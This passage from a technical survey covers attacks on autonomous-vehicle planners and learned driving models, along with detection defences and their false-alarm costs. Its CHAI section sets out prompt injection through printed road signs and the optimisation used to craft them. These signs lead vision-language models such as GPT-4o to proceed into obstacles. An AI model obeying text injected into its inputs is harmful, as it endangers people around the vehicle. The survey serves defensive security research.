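To determine which scenes are promising, the tool needs more than the planner's decision. In the example with the boxes, the free width exceeds the required width by 0.59 metres when the roadside is empty and by 0.19 metres with one box at the lane's edge. The planner keeps driving in both cases, but the second scene is much closer to a stop. PlanFuzz therefore reads such differences from inside the running code. In simplified form, it minimises

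D = Σ n · m

where the sum runs over the comparisons that can lead to a stop, n is the number of steps in the code from a comparison to the stop decision, and m measures how far the compared values are from changing its outcome.

### Nine flaws in three planners

The team used PlanFuzz to test the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0, and it found nine flaws. This Autoware release is much older than the current Autoware 2.0. The team recorded 40 drives in a simulator and used 28,789 planning decisions from them as starting points, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 11,912. PlanFuzz passed the true position and size of every object directly to the planner, so perception errors could not affect the results.

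| Planner | Situation | What triggers the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane following | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Lane change | A car following behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking vehicle | Another stationary object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking vehicle | Objects off the road | Permanent stop |
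| Apollo | Traffic-light junction | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic-light junction | A pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop-sign junction | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Lane following | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Lane following | Cars in the neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

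All seven Apollo flaws were present in both versions, although Baidu had redesigned the planner between them. The team tested Autoware only in lane following, so its lower count does not mean that it is safer.

Eight of the flaws come from overly cautious thresholds or logic. The other, in the fourth row, is a programming error. Apollo measures how much of its view each obstacle blocks, but it carried values over from one obstacle to the next, so two small boxes on opposite sides could count as one huge obstruction.

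PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that makes scenes lawful. A standard fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours. The comparison used only starting points from which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so a developer searching new code should expect to wait longer.

Wan and colleagues also report no false positives, meaning that every stop they found breaks one of their invariants. This is a weaker claim than saying every stop was unreasonable. A driver who won't proceed down an empty lane because of two boxes is clearly wrong, but many careful drivers would at least slow down for somebody standing beside a crossing, since that person may be about to step out.

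### Parked bicycles at a stop sign

The second case begins with bicycles parked beside a four-way stop. Apollo's planner adds them to the list of road users that arrived first, through a series of checks:

1. The object is a bicycle, so it counts as traffic. The planner does not check whether anyone is riding it.
2. The planner assigns the bicycle to the nearest lane within a fixed distance. That distance is larger than the full width of a highway lane, so a bicycle on the pavement can count as being in the lane.
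3. The lane has a stop sign and the bicycle is near the stop line, so the planner treats it as waiting for its turn.
4. The vehicle waits for the bicycle to leave, which never happens.

Apollo has a timeout for long waits, but it did not end this one. Fixing this by ignoring every motionless bicycle would be dangerous, because a cyclist waiting at the line is also motionless. The planner would need information on whether the bicycle has a rider.

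The team ran this case, the Autoware box case and the lane-change case more than ten times each in simulation with the complete stacks. The Autoware vehicle stopped about 10 metres from the boxes and was still there half an hour later. In the lane-change case, the Apollo vehicle stayed in its lane and missed its turn, although the next lane was empty.

They also tested the Autoware flaw with real sensor data. A person drove a Lincoln MKZ along a marked lane in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin outside the lane. When the team later ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly, and its planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This shows that the flaw still occurs with ordinary sensor noise, although the test did not have Autoware driving the car.

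The paper records no reply from Baidu or from Autoware's developers. It reports that all the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

### Cones and crowds

Nobody outside the companies can run PlanFuzz on a commercial robotaxi, because it needs the planner's source code. The closest evidence in *Too Afraid to Drive* is a passenger's video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that did not block its road. The screen inside showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault, but Waymo has not published the cause.

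In July 2023, members of the group Safe Street Rebel began to stop driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of empty cars. The group opposed plans to expand the services of Waymo and of Cruise, which General Motors owned. An eyewitness report in Classical WMHT's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes a car that switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. Mission Local (2023) reports that a small group on bicycles stopped three cars in one evening. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of incidents over a few months.

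Accounts differ on how a car starts again after someone puts a traffic cone on its bonnet. Urban@UW writes that the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, while *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones* (Thubron, 2023) cites city officials who said that technicians had to reset it. Waymo called the protest vandalism and, in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023), said that the group misunderstood how the cars work. It is therefore uncertain which part of the software stopped the cars. Stopping is a defensible response to an unknown object on the bonnet, because the object could block a sensor or fall into the road.

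Later incidents relied even more clearly on rules that the cars should keep:

- **San Francisco, 2025.** A crowd surrounded a Waymo at night and people climbed onto it. Three of the company's cars stalled until police cleared the street, as Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*, reports.
- **San Francisco, January 2026.** A man blocked a Waymo with three passengers inside and punched its windows for six minutes. The car drove off once he had stepped far enough away, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026).
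- **Denver, from September 2026.** A man reportedly blocked Waymos with his own car, put cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo recorded about 30 incidents, but prosecutors treated the matter as a civil one, as Cuthbertson reports in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*.

A car that refuses to drive into a person is working correctly, so blocking it this way is not semantic denial of service in the strict sense. A better planner could ignore boxes beside the road, but it could not drive out of a crowd without endangering someone. In 2024, when it served 100,000 trips a week, Waymo called such cases "exceedingly rare" in a statement reproduced in Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her* (2024).

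### The price of less caution

The obvious repair for the lane-width flaw is a smaller margin. For Apollo to pass two boxes at the edges of a 2.7-metre lane, the margin would have to fall from 0.4 metres to

(2.7 − 2.11) / 2 ≈ 0.29 metres

This margin has to cover all errors in the vehicle's position, the measured position of the boxes and the steering. Reid and colleagues' limit for sideways position error on local streets is also 0.29 metres, so an error that large would use up the whole margin. Hitting an empty box does little harm, but the same rule might apply to a wall or a lamp post.

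Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that depends on speed, because a slower car needs less room. For example, the margin could be 0.1 metres plus 0.03 metres for each metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s it would still be 0.4 metres, but at 6 m/s (22 km/h) it would be 0.28 metres and the car could pass. The boxes would then slow the car instead of stopping it permanently. The team did not build or test such a rule, and notes that it would also have to account for the vehicle's size and the state of the road.

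A safe rule for the pedestrian beside the crossing is harder to find. A needless stop does more harm the longer it lasts, and a person who has not moved for a minute is less likely to step out suddenly. A planner could therefore let the car creep forward after a while, but an attacker could keep it waiting by stepping towards the kerb now and then. The team also proposes detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but the car could not respond to a detection by stopping, since that is what the attacker wants.

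Commercial cars also sometimes fail to slow down when they should. On a Bay Area freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Making every rule less cautious would presumably cause more of these errors.

### Help for a car that is stuck

Remote assistance might help when a box stops the car, because a person can often see at once that the box is harmless. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines. They give the driving software suggestions but do not control the car directly. The public accounts do not explain whether a suggestion can override a planner's check that has wrongly marked a lane as blocked.

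Remote help has failed in several ways. The Waymo stuck at the cones requested remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and a roadside team had to come. The passengers attacked in January 2026 learned that support staff could not override the car's decision to stay put. Remote staff can also give unsafe advice. According to Blasting News, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that a remote assistant had told a Waymo to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

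If advice does not work, someone has to go to the car. Blasting News reports that police officers or firefighters moved stuck Waymos at least six times in the months before March 2026. In one case, a highway patrol officer drove the car away about 30 minutes after the call for help. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but the head of San Francisco's emergency management department objects that emergency workers are becoming the company's default roadside service.

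The delay matters most when the car blocks emergency responders. In Austin in March 2026, a stopped Waymo temporarily blocked responders on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, traffic and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymos, and some ran out of battery power before roadside crews and tow trucks could recover them, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Neither incident was an attack, but an attacker who stopped several cars at once could cause similar delays.

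## End-to-end and vision-language driving models

An end-to-end driving model uses one neural network to turn camera images, sometimes with LiDAR data, into the path the car should follow, so it has no hand-written planner to exploit. Engineers train the whole network together on recorded driving. A vision-language model can also answer questions about an image in words, and some research systems use its answers to choose a manoeuvre. Both designs are safe only if the network has learned in training to ignore everything in the image that should not affect driving.

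### What is on the road

In 2022, researchers could still describe end-to-end driving as a technology for demonstrations, but that no longer describes openpilot. It uses a single learned model, and the supervising driver is the main check on that model. Autoware 2.0 still uses a rule-based planner by default and offers learned planning only as an alternative.

Much less is public about driverless services. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Waymo, Baidu's Apollo Go and the lorry operator Aurora as evidence that such services are in commercial use. They also say that learned models mapping camera images to driving decisions are central to many modern stacks, but not which of the three companies relies on one.

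All the attacks described below targeted research models, and none involved a commercial car. Researchers tested them in simulators, on recorded images or on small model vehicles.

### From pixels to path

In a modular stack, an attacker who hides a car from the detector still has to get that error past the tracker, sensor fusion and the planner. Several of these steps involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two bounding boxes overlap enough to match. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the decision, so a gradient search has no direction to follow.

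An end-to-end network lets the attacker compute how each pixel affects the path. If f is the network, x the camera image and y* the path the attacker wants, the attacker can look for a change δ that will

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y*‖²

The attacker can therefore target the car's movement directly, without having to work out which missed detection would cause it. There is also no separate tracker to remember a hidden car for two seconds. But one wrong path need not cause a crash, because the network computes a new path from the next image, and the car can steer back if the attack fails on that image.

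### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two end-to-end models, TransFuser and InterFuser, in closed loop in the simulator CARLA. Both combine cameras with LiDAR. The team altered only the camera images and assumed an attacker who could neither inspect the models nor query them. It imitated three attacks in software:

- **Acoustic blur.** Sound disturbs the motion sensors that steady the camera, which smears the image.
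- **Electromagnetic interference.** A radio signal enters the camera's circuits and leaves coloured strips in the image.
- **Ghost objects.** Small digital changes, designed on other models, make object detectors report things that are not there.

The models drove a route of 1,130 metres in dense traffic. Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows the scores when the attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh. The interference was at the strongest level tested, and the ghost objects were the fainter of two versions.

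| Attack | TransFuser: every frame / 4th / 11th | InterFuser: every frame / 4th / 11th |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| Interference | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |
| Ghost objects | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |

Continuous blur severely impaired both models. TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, although its LiDAR data were correct throughout. InterFuser completed only 9 per cent of the route and spent 45 per cent of its driving outside its lane.

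Only the effect of blur is large and consistent enough to be convincing. The other results are erratic. Strong interference in every frame stopped TransFuser after about three metres, without a collision, while the same interference in every fourth frame did no harm. InterFuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because in the clean run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and one collision with a vehicle is enough to lower a score from 100 to 60.

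Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, called AD² like the paper, that needs no access to the driving model. A small network compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, then compares them with the previous set, and classifies the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, in about 0.16 milliseconds each.

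The detector got that perfect score only on the kinds of attack it had been trained on. When the team used anomaly detection, without training on the attacks, blur stood out but the other two attacks were hard to distinguish from clean images. The team did not test an adaptive attack. A printed patch might also escape the detector, since a real object looks consistent across cameras.

Even without a single false alarm, 1,780 clean samples are too few to establish a low rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as

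3 / 1,780 ≈ 0.17 per cent

which at 20 frames a second would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The team suggests switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but left building one to future work.

### Alterations too faint to notice

The blur in those tests was plain to see. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked for changes that a person would miss. Their method uses a generative model, which converts a camera image into a compact code and back into an image. The attacker adjusts the code and the conversion slightly, so that the new image x′ looks like the original x but will

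maximise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖²

where Φ stands for the features that the driving model's transformer computes from an image. A transformer is a type of network that relates all parts of its input to each other. The search gives extra weight to the road and to the areas on which the transformer relies most.

The main target was SimLingo, which combines a vision-language model with path planning. Without an attack, it completed all ten routes in CARLA. With one in every ten frames altered, average route completion fell to 17.3 per cent, the off-road rate rose from zero to 40.1 per cent, and SimLingo averaged 1.5 collisions per route.

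Route completion alone is a poor measure of danger. An older attack that shifts the image's colours reduced completion to zero by preventing the car from setting off, so it hit nothing. The new attack let the car drive but sent it off the road.

The attack would be hard to carry out on a real vehicle because the attacker has to replace images between the camera and the driving software. Each altered image also took about 6.7 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics card. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing the pattern in advance and printing it on roadside objects, but they did not test this.

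They also claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer. However, the method uses gradients from that transformer, so the attacker needs its weights or must hope that images designed on another model will transfer. Images designed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in 12.8 per cent of cases. Images designed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7 per cent, but five older and quite different attacks reached between 45 and 51 per cent in the same direction, so SimLingo may react badly to many kinds of altered image.

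### Leading a car to another destination

Sun and colleagues designed JackZebra to make a car drive normally to a place the attacker has chosen, whereas most attacks aim to make the car crash or stop. The attacker uses a vehicle with a screen on its back, which drives ahead of the victim's car. They imagine a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city who does not notice the wrong turn.

The attacker prepares a set of patches in advance, each designed to make the victim steer in a particular direction. The design method differs from the averaging over views described at the start of the report. For each patch, the software repeatedly looks for the surroundings in which it works worst, then improves the patch for those surroundings:

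minimise over δ the maximum over c of L(f(c, δ), y*)

Here δ is the patch, c is the surroundings and other inputs within set limits, y* is the desired path, and L is the error between that path and the one the network f outputs.

A camera on the attacking vehicle monitors the victim vehicle. If the victim turns too little, the screen changes to a patch that causes a sharper turn. With earlier patch attacks, the victim could recover its route, but here the screen shows a new patch when the victim starts to recover. At red lights and stop signs, the attacking vehicle stops and switches off the screen so that the victim stops too.

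Two driving models, SimLingo and the simpler TCP, each reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 diverted routes in the CARLA simulator. Across both models, success fell on longer routes, from 25 of 26 attempts with one junction to 20 of 26 with three. If that decline continued at the same rate, a diversion through ten junctions would work about four times in ten. This estimate is rough because some failures came from simulator crashes, narrow roads or traffic lights that separated the vehicles.

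The hijacked car drove about as smoothly as a car driving the same route normally. It ran no red lights, but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. The study had no passengers, so it did not test whether people would notice the attack. In a separate test of 14 weather and lighting conditions on one route, the attack worked fully in 11. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the other three, and reflected evening light changed its colours in the third.

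A filter that smooths suspicious patterns in the image reduced the number of successful hijacks of TCP from 13 out of 14 to 9. This reduction overstates the filter's protection, because in the four additional attacks that failed, the victim followed at least 98 per cent of the attacker's route before drifting off it.

These results mostly assume that the attacker has the victim's model weights or a very similar model. Patches made for one version of TCP also worked well on two others, but all three versions share the same basic design. Transfer to a company's model that is unknown to the attacker would be much harder.

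In the physical test, TCP steered a small model car that followed another model car carrying a phone screen. The left-turn patch changed the average steering angle to 20.5 degrees left, and the right-turn patches changed it to between 10 and 13 degrees right. The test shows that the patches could control the steering, but not that they could divert a car from its route, because the victim car only had to drive straight on an indoor floor.

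A vehicle normally has its planned route and satellite position as well as its camera, so comparing its position with the route should reveal a wrong turn soon after it happens. Sun and colleagues recommend such cross-checks, using maps, satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

### Text that becomes an instruction

The signs described earlier in the report fooled a detector into missing a sign or reporting the wrong one. Such a detector cannot interpret a board with the word "Proceed", because it has learned no class for such boards. A vision-language model can read the board and may treat the text as an instruction.

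*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt injection through signs, in which text that a model should treat as information changes what it does. Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one example, the model detected pedestrians on a crossing and correctly chose to stop despite a sign saying "Proceed". When the team changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model chose to drive.

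CHAI therefore searches for the best combination of wording and appearance in two stages:

1. A language model suggests short phrases. The software adds each phrase to a set of images as a plain sign, asks the target model what the vehicle should do, and reports the result back so that the next suggestions improve. This produces a small dictionary of promising phrases.
2. An optimiser tries many combinations of phrase and colours, keeps those that work best, and draws its next samples mostly from similar ones.

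The goal is a single sign that works on as many images as possible:

maximise Σ [ f(p, xᵢ with sign s) = yᵢ ]

The sum counts the images xᵢ for which the model f, given its standing instructions p, outputs the action yᵢ that the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know those instructions and be able to query the same model many times.

For the driving test, the team used the method of DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. They tested two general-purpose models that they had not trained for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. On the images used to design them, the signs made GPT-4o choose the attacker's action in 81.8 per cent of cases and InternVL in 54.7 per cent.

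The models differ by more than these figures show, because a model sometimes chooses the attacker's action even when no sign is present. The next table gives the rates on images the optimiser had not used and on photographs from a small robotic vehicle.

| Test | GPT-4o: no sign → sign | InternVL: no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
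| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

On the new driving images, the sign added about 80 percentage points to GPT-4o's rate but only 18 to InternVL's. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its being better at reading text. If they are right, a more capable model is easier to attack this way, at least until its developers train it not to follow such text. InternVL often chose a wrong action even without a sign, which is a separate safety problem.

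Both the wording and the appearance of the signs affected how often the model followed them. In a test with signs meant to make the vehicle proceed, GPT-4o followed them 84.2 per cent of the time with the full method, 66.2 per cent with plain colours and 58.3 per cent with a poorly chosen phrase. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples. In another example, the model followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was in view.

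For the small-vehicle test, the team printed the signs and placed a second robotic vehicle in the way, so that the correct command was to stop. They took photographs in different positions and lighting and counted the model's answers. This shows that a printed sign works through a real camera. However, the reported rates measure the model's commands rather than collisions, and a full-size car's camera would capture the sign from farther away and for less time. The team's only closed-loop result comes from a simulation in which a drone landed on an unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs.

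There is also little evidence that cars on sale work this way. Burbano and colleagues justify using general-purpose models by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow them, but the source they cite describes PX4, autopilot software used mainly in drones. They did not test models trained specifically for driving.

Ignoring all text would stop the attack, but a driverless car sometimes has to follow a temporary sign or one held by a road worker. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources would rule out these signs too. The model would have to check whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, and reject "Proceed" when somebody is standing in front of the car.

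### Checkable outputs and brittle interfaces

Critics argue that end-to-end designs are harder to protect because they produce no intermediate outputs to check. Defences such as CARLO, PercepGuard and LD3 check a reported object or a position estimate, and a network that outputs only a path provides neither.

Supporters of end-to-end driving reply that separate modules pass their errors along and that engineers cannot optimise them together. Attacks that hijack the tracker or misdirect the search for traffic lights exploit the interfaces between modules. An end-to-end network has neither interface, although it could learn similar weaknesses that are harder to find.

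Neither argument is enough to settle which design is safer, because none of these studies ran the same attack on both a modular stack and an end-to-end model. Zeng and colleagues call TransFuser "modular", but Sahu and colleagues class it as end-to-end, and its sensor fusion and path prediction are trained together.

A designer can also combine the two approaches. InterFuser predicts a path, a map of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic signals, and a separate safety controller uses the map and signal state to limit the car's actions. InterFuser averaged 56.7 across all 18 attack settings in *AD²*, compared with 34.7 for TransFuser, although InterFuser scored lower before the attacks. Sahu and colleagues credit the safety controller, but the models differ in other ways too. The controller also failed under continuous blur, probably because the object map came partly from the same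 blurred images.

In CHAI's small-vehicle test, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. This system also lacked a simple rule that could have blocked the command based on the written warning. A more reliable rule would use a measurement that the sign cannot affect, such as the radar or LiDAR distance to the obstacle.

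## Defences, their limits and what regulation requires

Consistency checks, such as a rule that compares a planned movement with a LiDAR distance, are the most common type of defence in this field. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found nine defences in eight papers. Six checked consistency and three were meant to make the model more robust. None was meant to prevent attacks, whereas a third of the defences in a comparable survey of drone security were.

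### What each defence assumes

| Type of defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Compares a measurement with another source or a physical law | The attacker cannot make both agree |
| Robust training | Trains the model on attacked inputs | Later attacks resemble those in training |
| Certified defence | Proves that no change within a set limit can succeed undetected | The attack stays within the limit |
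| Sensor hardening | Makes the sensor reject foreign signals | The attack uses a signal the sensor can recognise as foreign |

Consistency checks can compare very different kinds of data. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer the car's manoeuvre from the front camera, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It compares this with the manoeuvre that the satellite positions imply. The team simulated false turns, frozen positions and a position that drifts while the car is stationary. To save computing, the model runs only when the vehicle's sensors indicate a new manoeuvre, so a slow sideways drift like the one FusionRipper causes might never trigger it.

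Other checks rely on motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes one that predicts where each object should be in the next LiDAR scan and compares this with the detector's output. It detected false cars with a success rate of 98 per cent and processed 41 scans a second, about four times as many as a typical LiDAR produces. But false motion can also be smooth, as with Ju and colleagues' painted car, which seems to drift towards the victim's path. They expect such checks and sensor fusion to reduce the weakness without removing it.

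Robust training looks for network weights θ that work well even under the worst permitted change δ:

minimise over θ E[ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Adversarial training requires generating new attacks repeatedly as the model learns. According to *IPG* (2025), computing a new patch at every training step is impractical for object detectors because a patch can appear almost anywhere on any object in the image. The benefit can also be small. When Lou and colleagues retrained a trajectory predictor on their attack, the share of forecasts that crossed the victim's path fell only from 40 to 35 per cent. In normal scenes, the average error at the end of the forecast rose from 2.18 to 2.22 metres.

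Sensor hardening, such as LiDAR pulse fingerprinting, does not help against a printed patch or a shaped object, which the sensor measures correctly.

### PercepGuard

Several attacks described earlier evaded PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves like other members of its class. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), by Man, Muller and colleagues, presented PercepGuard as a defence against a narrower threat, in which an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a car and displays a pattern that makes the detector classify the car as a person. A self-driving vehicle behind it might then brake hard on a motorway.

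PercepGuard works in three steps:

1. The detector and tracker supply the object's class c and a sequence of boxes. Four numbers describe each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width.
2. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary with each new box, estimates a class c′ from the boxes alone.
3. If c′ differs from c after at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

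Five frames take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. PercepGuard does not examine the image itself, so it needs no information about how the attacker produced the wrong class.

The team first tested the defence on BDD100K, a public dataset of recorded drives, using patches that caused cars to be misclassified as people. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When the patch also changed the shape of the bounding boxes to evade the defence, the detection rate fell to 85.7 per cent for the largest patch. A car ahead at a constant distance and a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary vehicle both barely move in the image, so the attacker only has to make the car's box tall and narrow, like a pedestrian's.

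Man and colleagues responded by adding the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs. These speeds make it implausible that an object staying just ahead of a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h is a person. The table shows detection rates for adaptive attacks with the largest patch.

| Inputs to PercepGuard | Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
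| Boxes only | Camera | 85.7% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Boxes and speeds | All three | 72.7% |

The first row comes from BDD100K and the others from a simulator, so part of the improvement to 99.4 per cent may be due to the change of dataset. The vehicle's own speed matters more than the relative speed from the LiDAR, which the network can partly infer from how the box grows or shrinks. The extra inputs also give an attacker who controls every sensor more to manipulate.

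In road tests with a 40-inch screen and a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a normal speed for a pedestrian. These tests used the smallest patches. They did not include the largest, which had evaded PercepGuard most often on recorded drives, because those would need a screen of about 120 inches.

PercepGuard cannot detect an attack that hides an object, because a hidden object has no track to check. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, compared the two on 147 attacked sequences. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, lower than the 0.812 to 0.834 of three versions of the rival, though the paper called the results comparable. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

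### Proof against any patch of a given size

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee rather than a success rate against known attacks. One common method assumes that the attacker can put any pattern inside a patch of limited size, at a location the defender does not know. The defender masks different parts of the image in turn, using enough masks that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is, and runs the classifier on every masked version.

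Let x be the clean image with correct label y, x′ the image with the patch, and m the mask that covers the patch. Masking removes the only difference between the two images, so

m(x′) = m(x)

If the classifier f gives the correct label y for every masked version of the clean image, then f(m(x′)) = y. A successful attack requires f(x′) ≠ y, so the masked and unmasked results disagree and the defence raises an alarm. This holds for any pattern in the patch, even if the attacker knows the defence.

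The guarantee applies only to images that meet the condition about the masked versions. A distant stop sign may be so small that one mask hides it. The results then disagree even without an attack, and the simple rule raises a false alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses of earlier methods, which are such disagreements and images that the classifier gets wrong without a patch. The paper's method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to some of these images.

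Running the classifier many times also takes time. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can start at 193 horizontal positions. A mask 64 pixels wide covers the patch at 33 of them, so the defender needs six masks across and six down, or 36 in all. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and the runs happen one after another, the check takes 0.36 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need more computing power in the car.

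*CertMask* (2025) uses geometry to find a set of masks that guarantees full coverage with computation that grows only linearly. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. A defence for driving must handle both, because a car receives a stream of images and the attacker chooses the size of the patch. A proof about image labels also does not guarantee that the car will brake safely. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found no certified defence for driving systems, and described extending such defences from small digital changes to physical and sensor attacks as an open problem.

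### One false alarm in a million frames

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm only once in a million frames. At 20 frames a second, this happens every

1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 seconds

or about 14 hours of driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States. If each drove 14 hours a day, this monitor would cause about 8,000 false alarms a day across the fleet. If every alarm stopped the car, passengers and other drivers would notice these stops long before the first attack.

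PercepGuard falsely flags 5 per cent of harmless objects. BDD100K's tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or roughly 81 per clip. At that rate, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms per clip, or one every ten seconds. Many would involve parked or distant cars that do not affect the vehicle's path, and some tracks may be too short to check. But even a small fraction of these alarms would be too many if each one made the vehicle brake.

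Real attacks are presumably very rare, so most alarms would be false even with an excellent detector. If an attacker alters one object in 100,000, a detector with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate raises about 5,000 false alarms for every attack it detects.

Requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds reduces responses to false alarms, but by less when errors persist from frame to frame. If a monitor raised false alarms independently in one frame in 1,000, three in a row would occur about once in a billion frames, or once in 14,000 hours at 20 frames per second. But glare or an unusual vehicle usually affects many successive frames. If a false alarm starts every 1,000 frames and has an even chance of continuing into each following frame, one in four lasts at least three frames. The car would then respond to a false alarm about every 200 seconds.

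Published tests are rarely large enough to show that a detector's false alarm rate is acceptable. The AD² detector of Sahu and colleagues is fast enough for real-time use, but the team tested it on only 1,780 clean samples. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that its false alarm rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent clean samples with no false alarms. At 20 samples a second, that is about 42 hours of driving, and in practice much more, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent.

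Some tests do not measure false alarms. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their real-time LiDAR filter by its detection rate and processing time, but they define both only for attacked scans, so neither measure shows how often the filter removes genuine points on an ordinary road.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner instead of telling it to ignore the object. This is sensible because a car misclassified as a person is still an obstacle, and the vehicle behind could hit it if the planner ignored it.

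Stopping lets an attacker immobilise the car by triggering the alarm, without having to fool the detector. Slowing down is often a reasonable compromise. The car could keep the suspicious object in its plan, slow to 30 km/h and collect more measurements from closer up. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 6 metres from 30 km/h. An attacker could repeat the attack and delay the car, but traffic would keep moving.

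The right response also depends on which measurement is in doubt. If the car's estimate of its position is wrong, slowing down will not keep it in its lane, so the car has to steer by another source, as LD3 does with the lane lines. At Level 2, the system can warn the driver, but the warning would usually come too late against an attack as fast as the road patch.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) criticises research on LiDAR defences for assuming that they will usually work. It examines whether the safety controller can keep the car safe when a defence misses the attack and perception is still wrong. The controller is unlikely to do so if it gets its distances from the same false list of obstacles.

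### Attackers who know the defence

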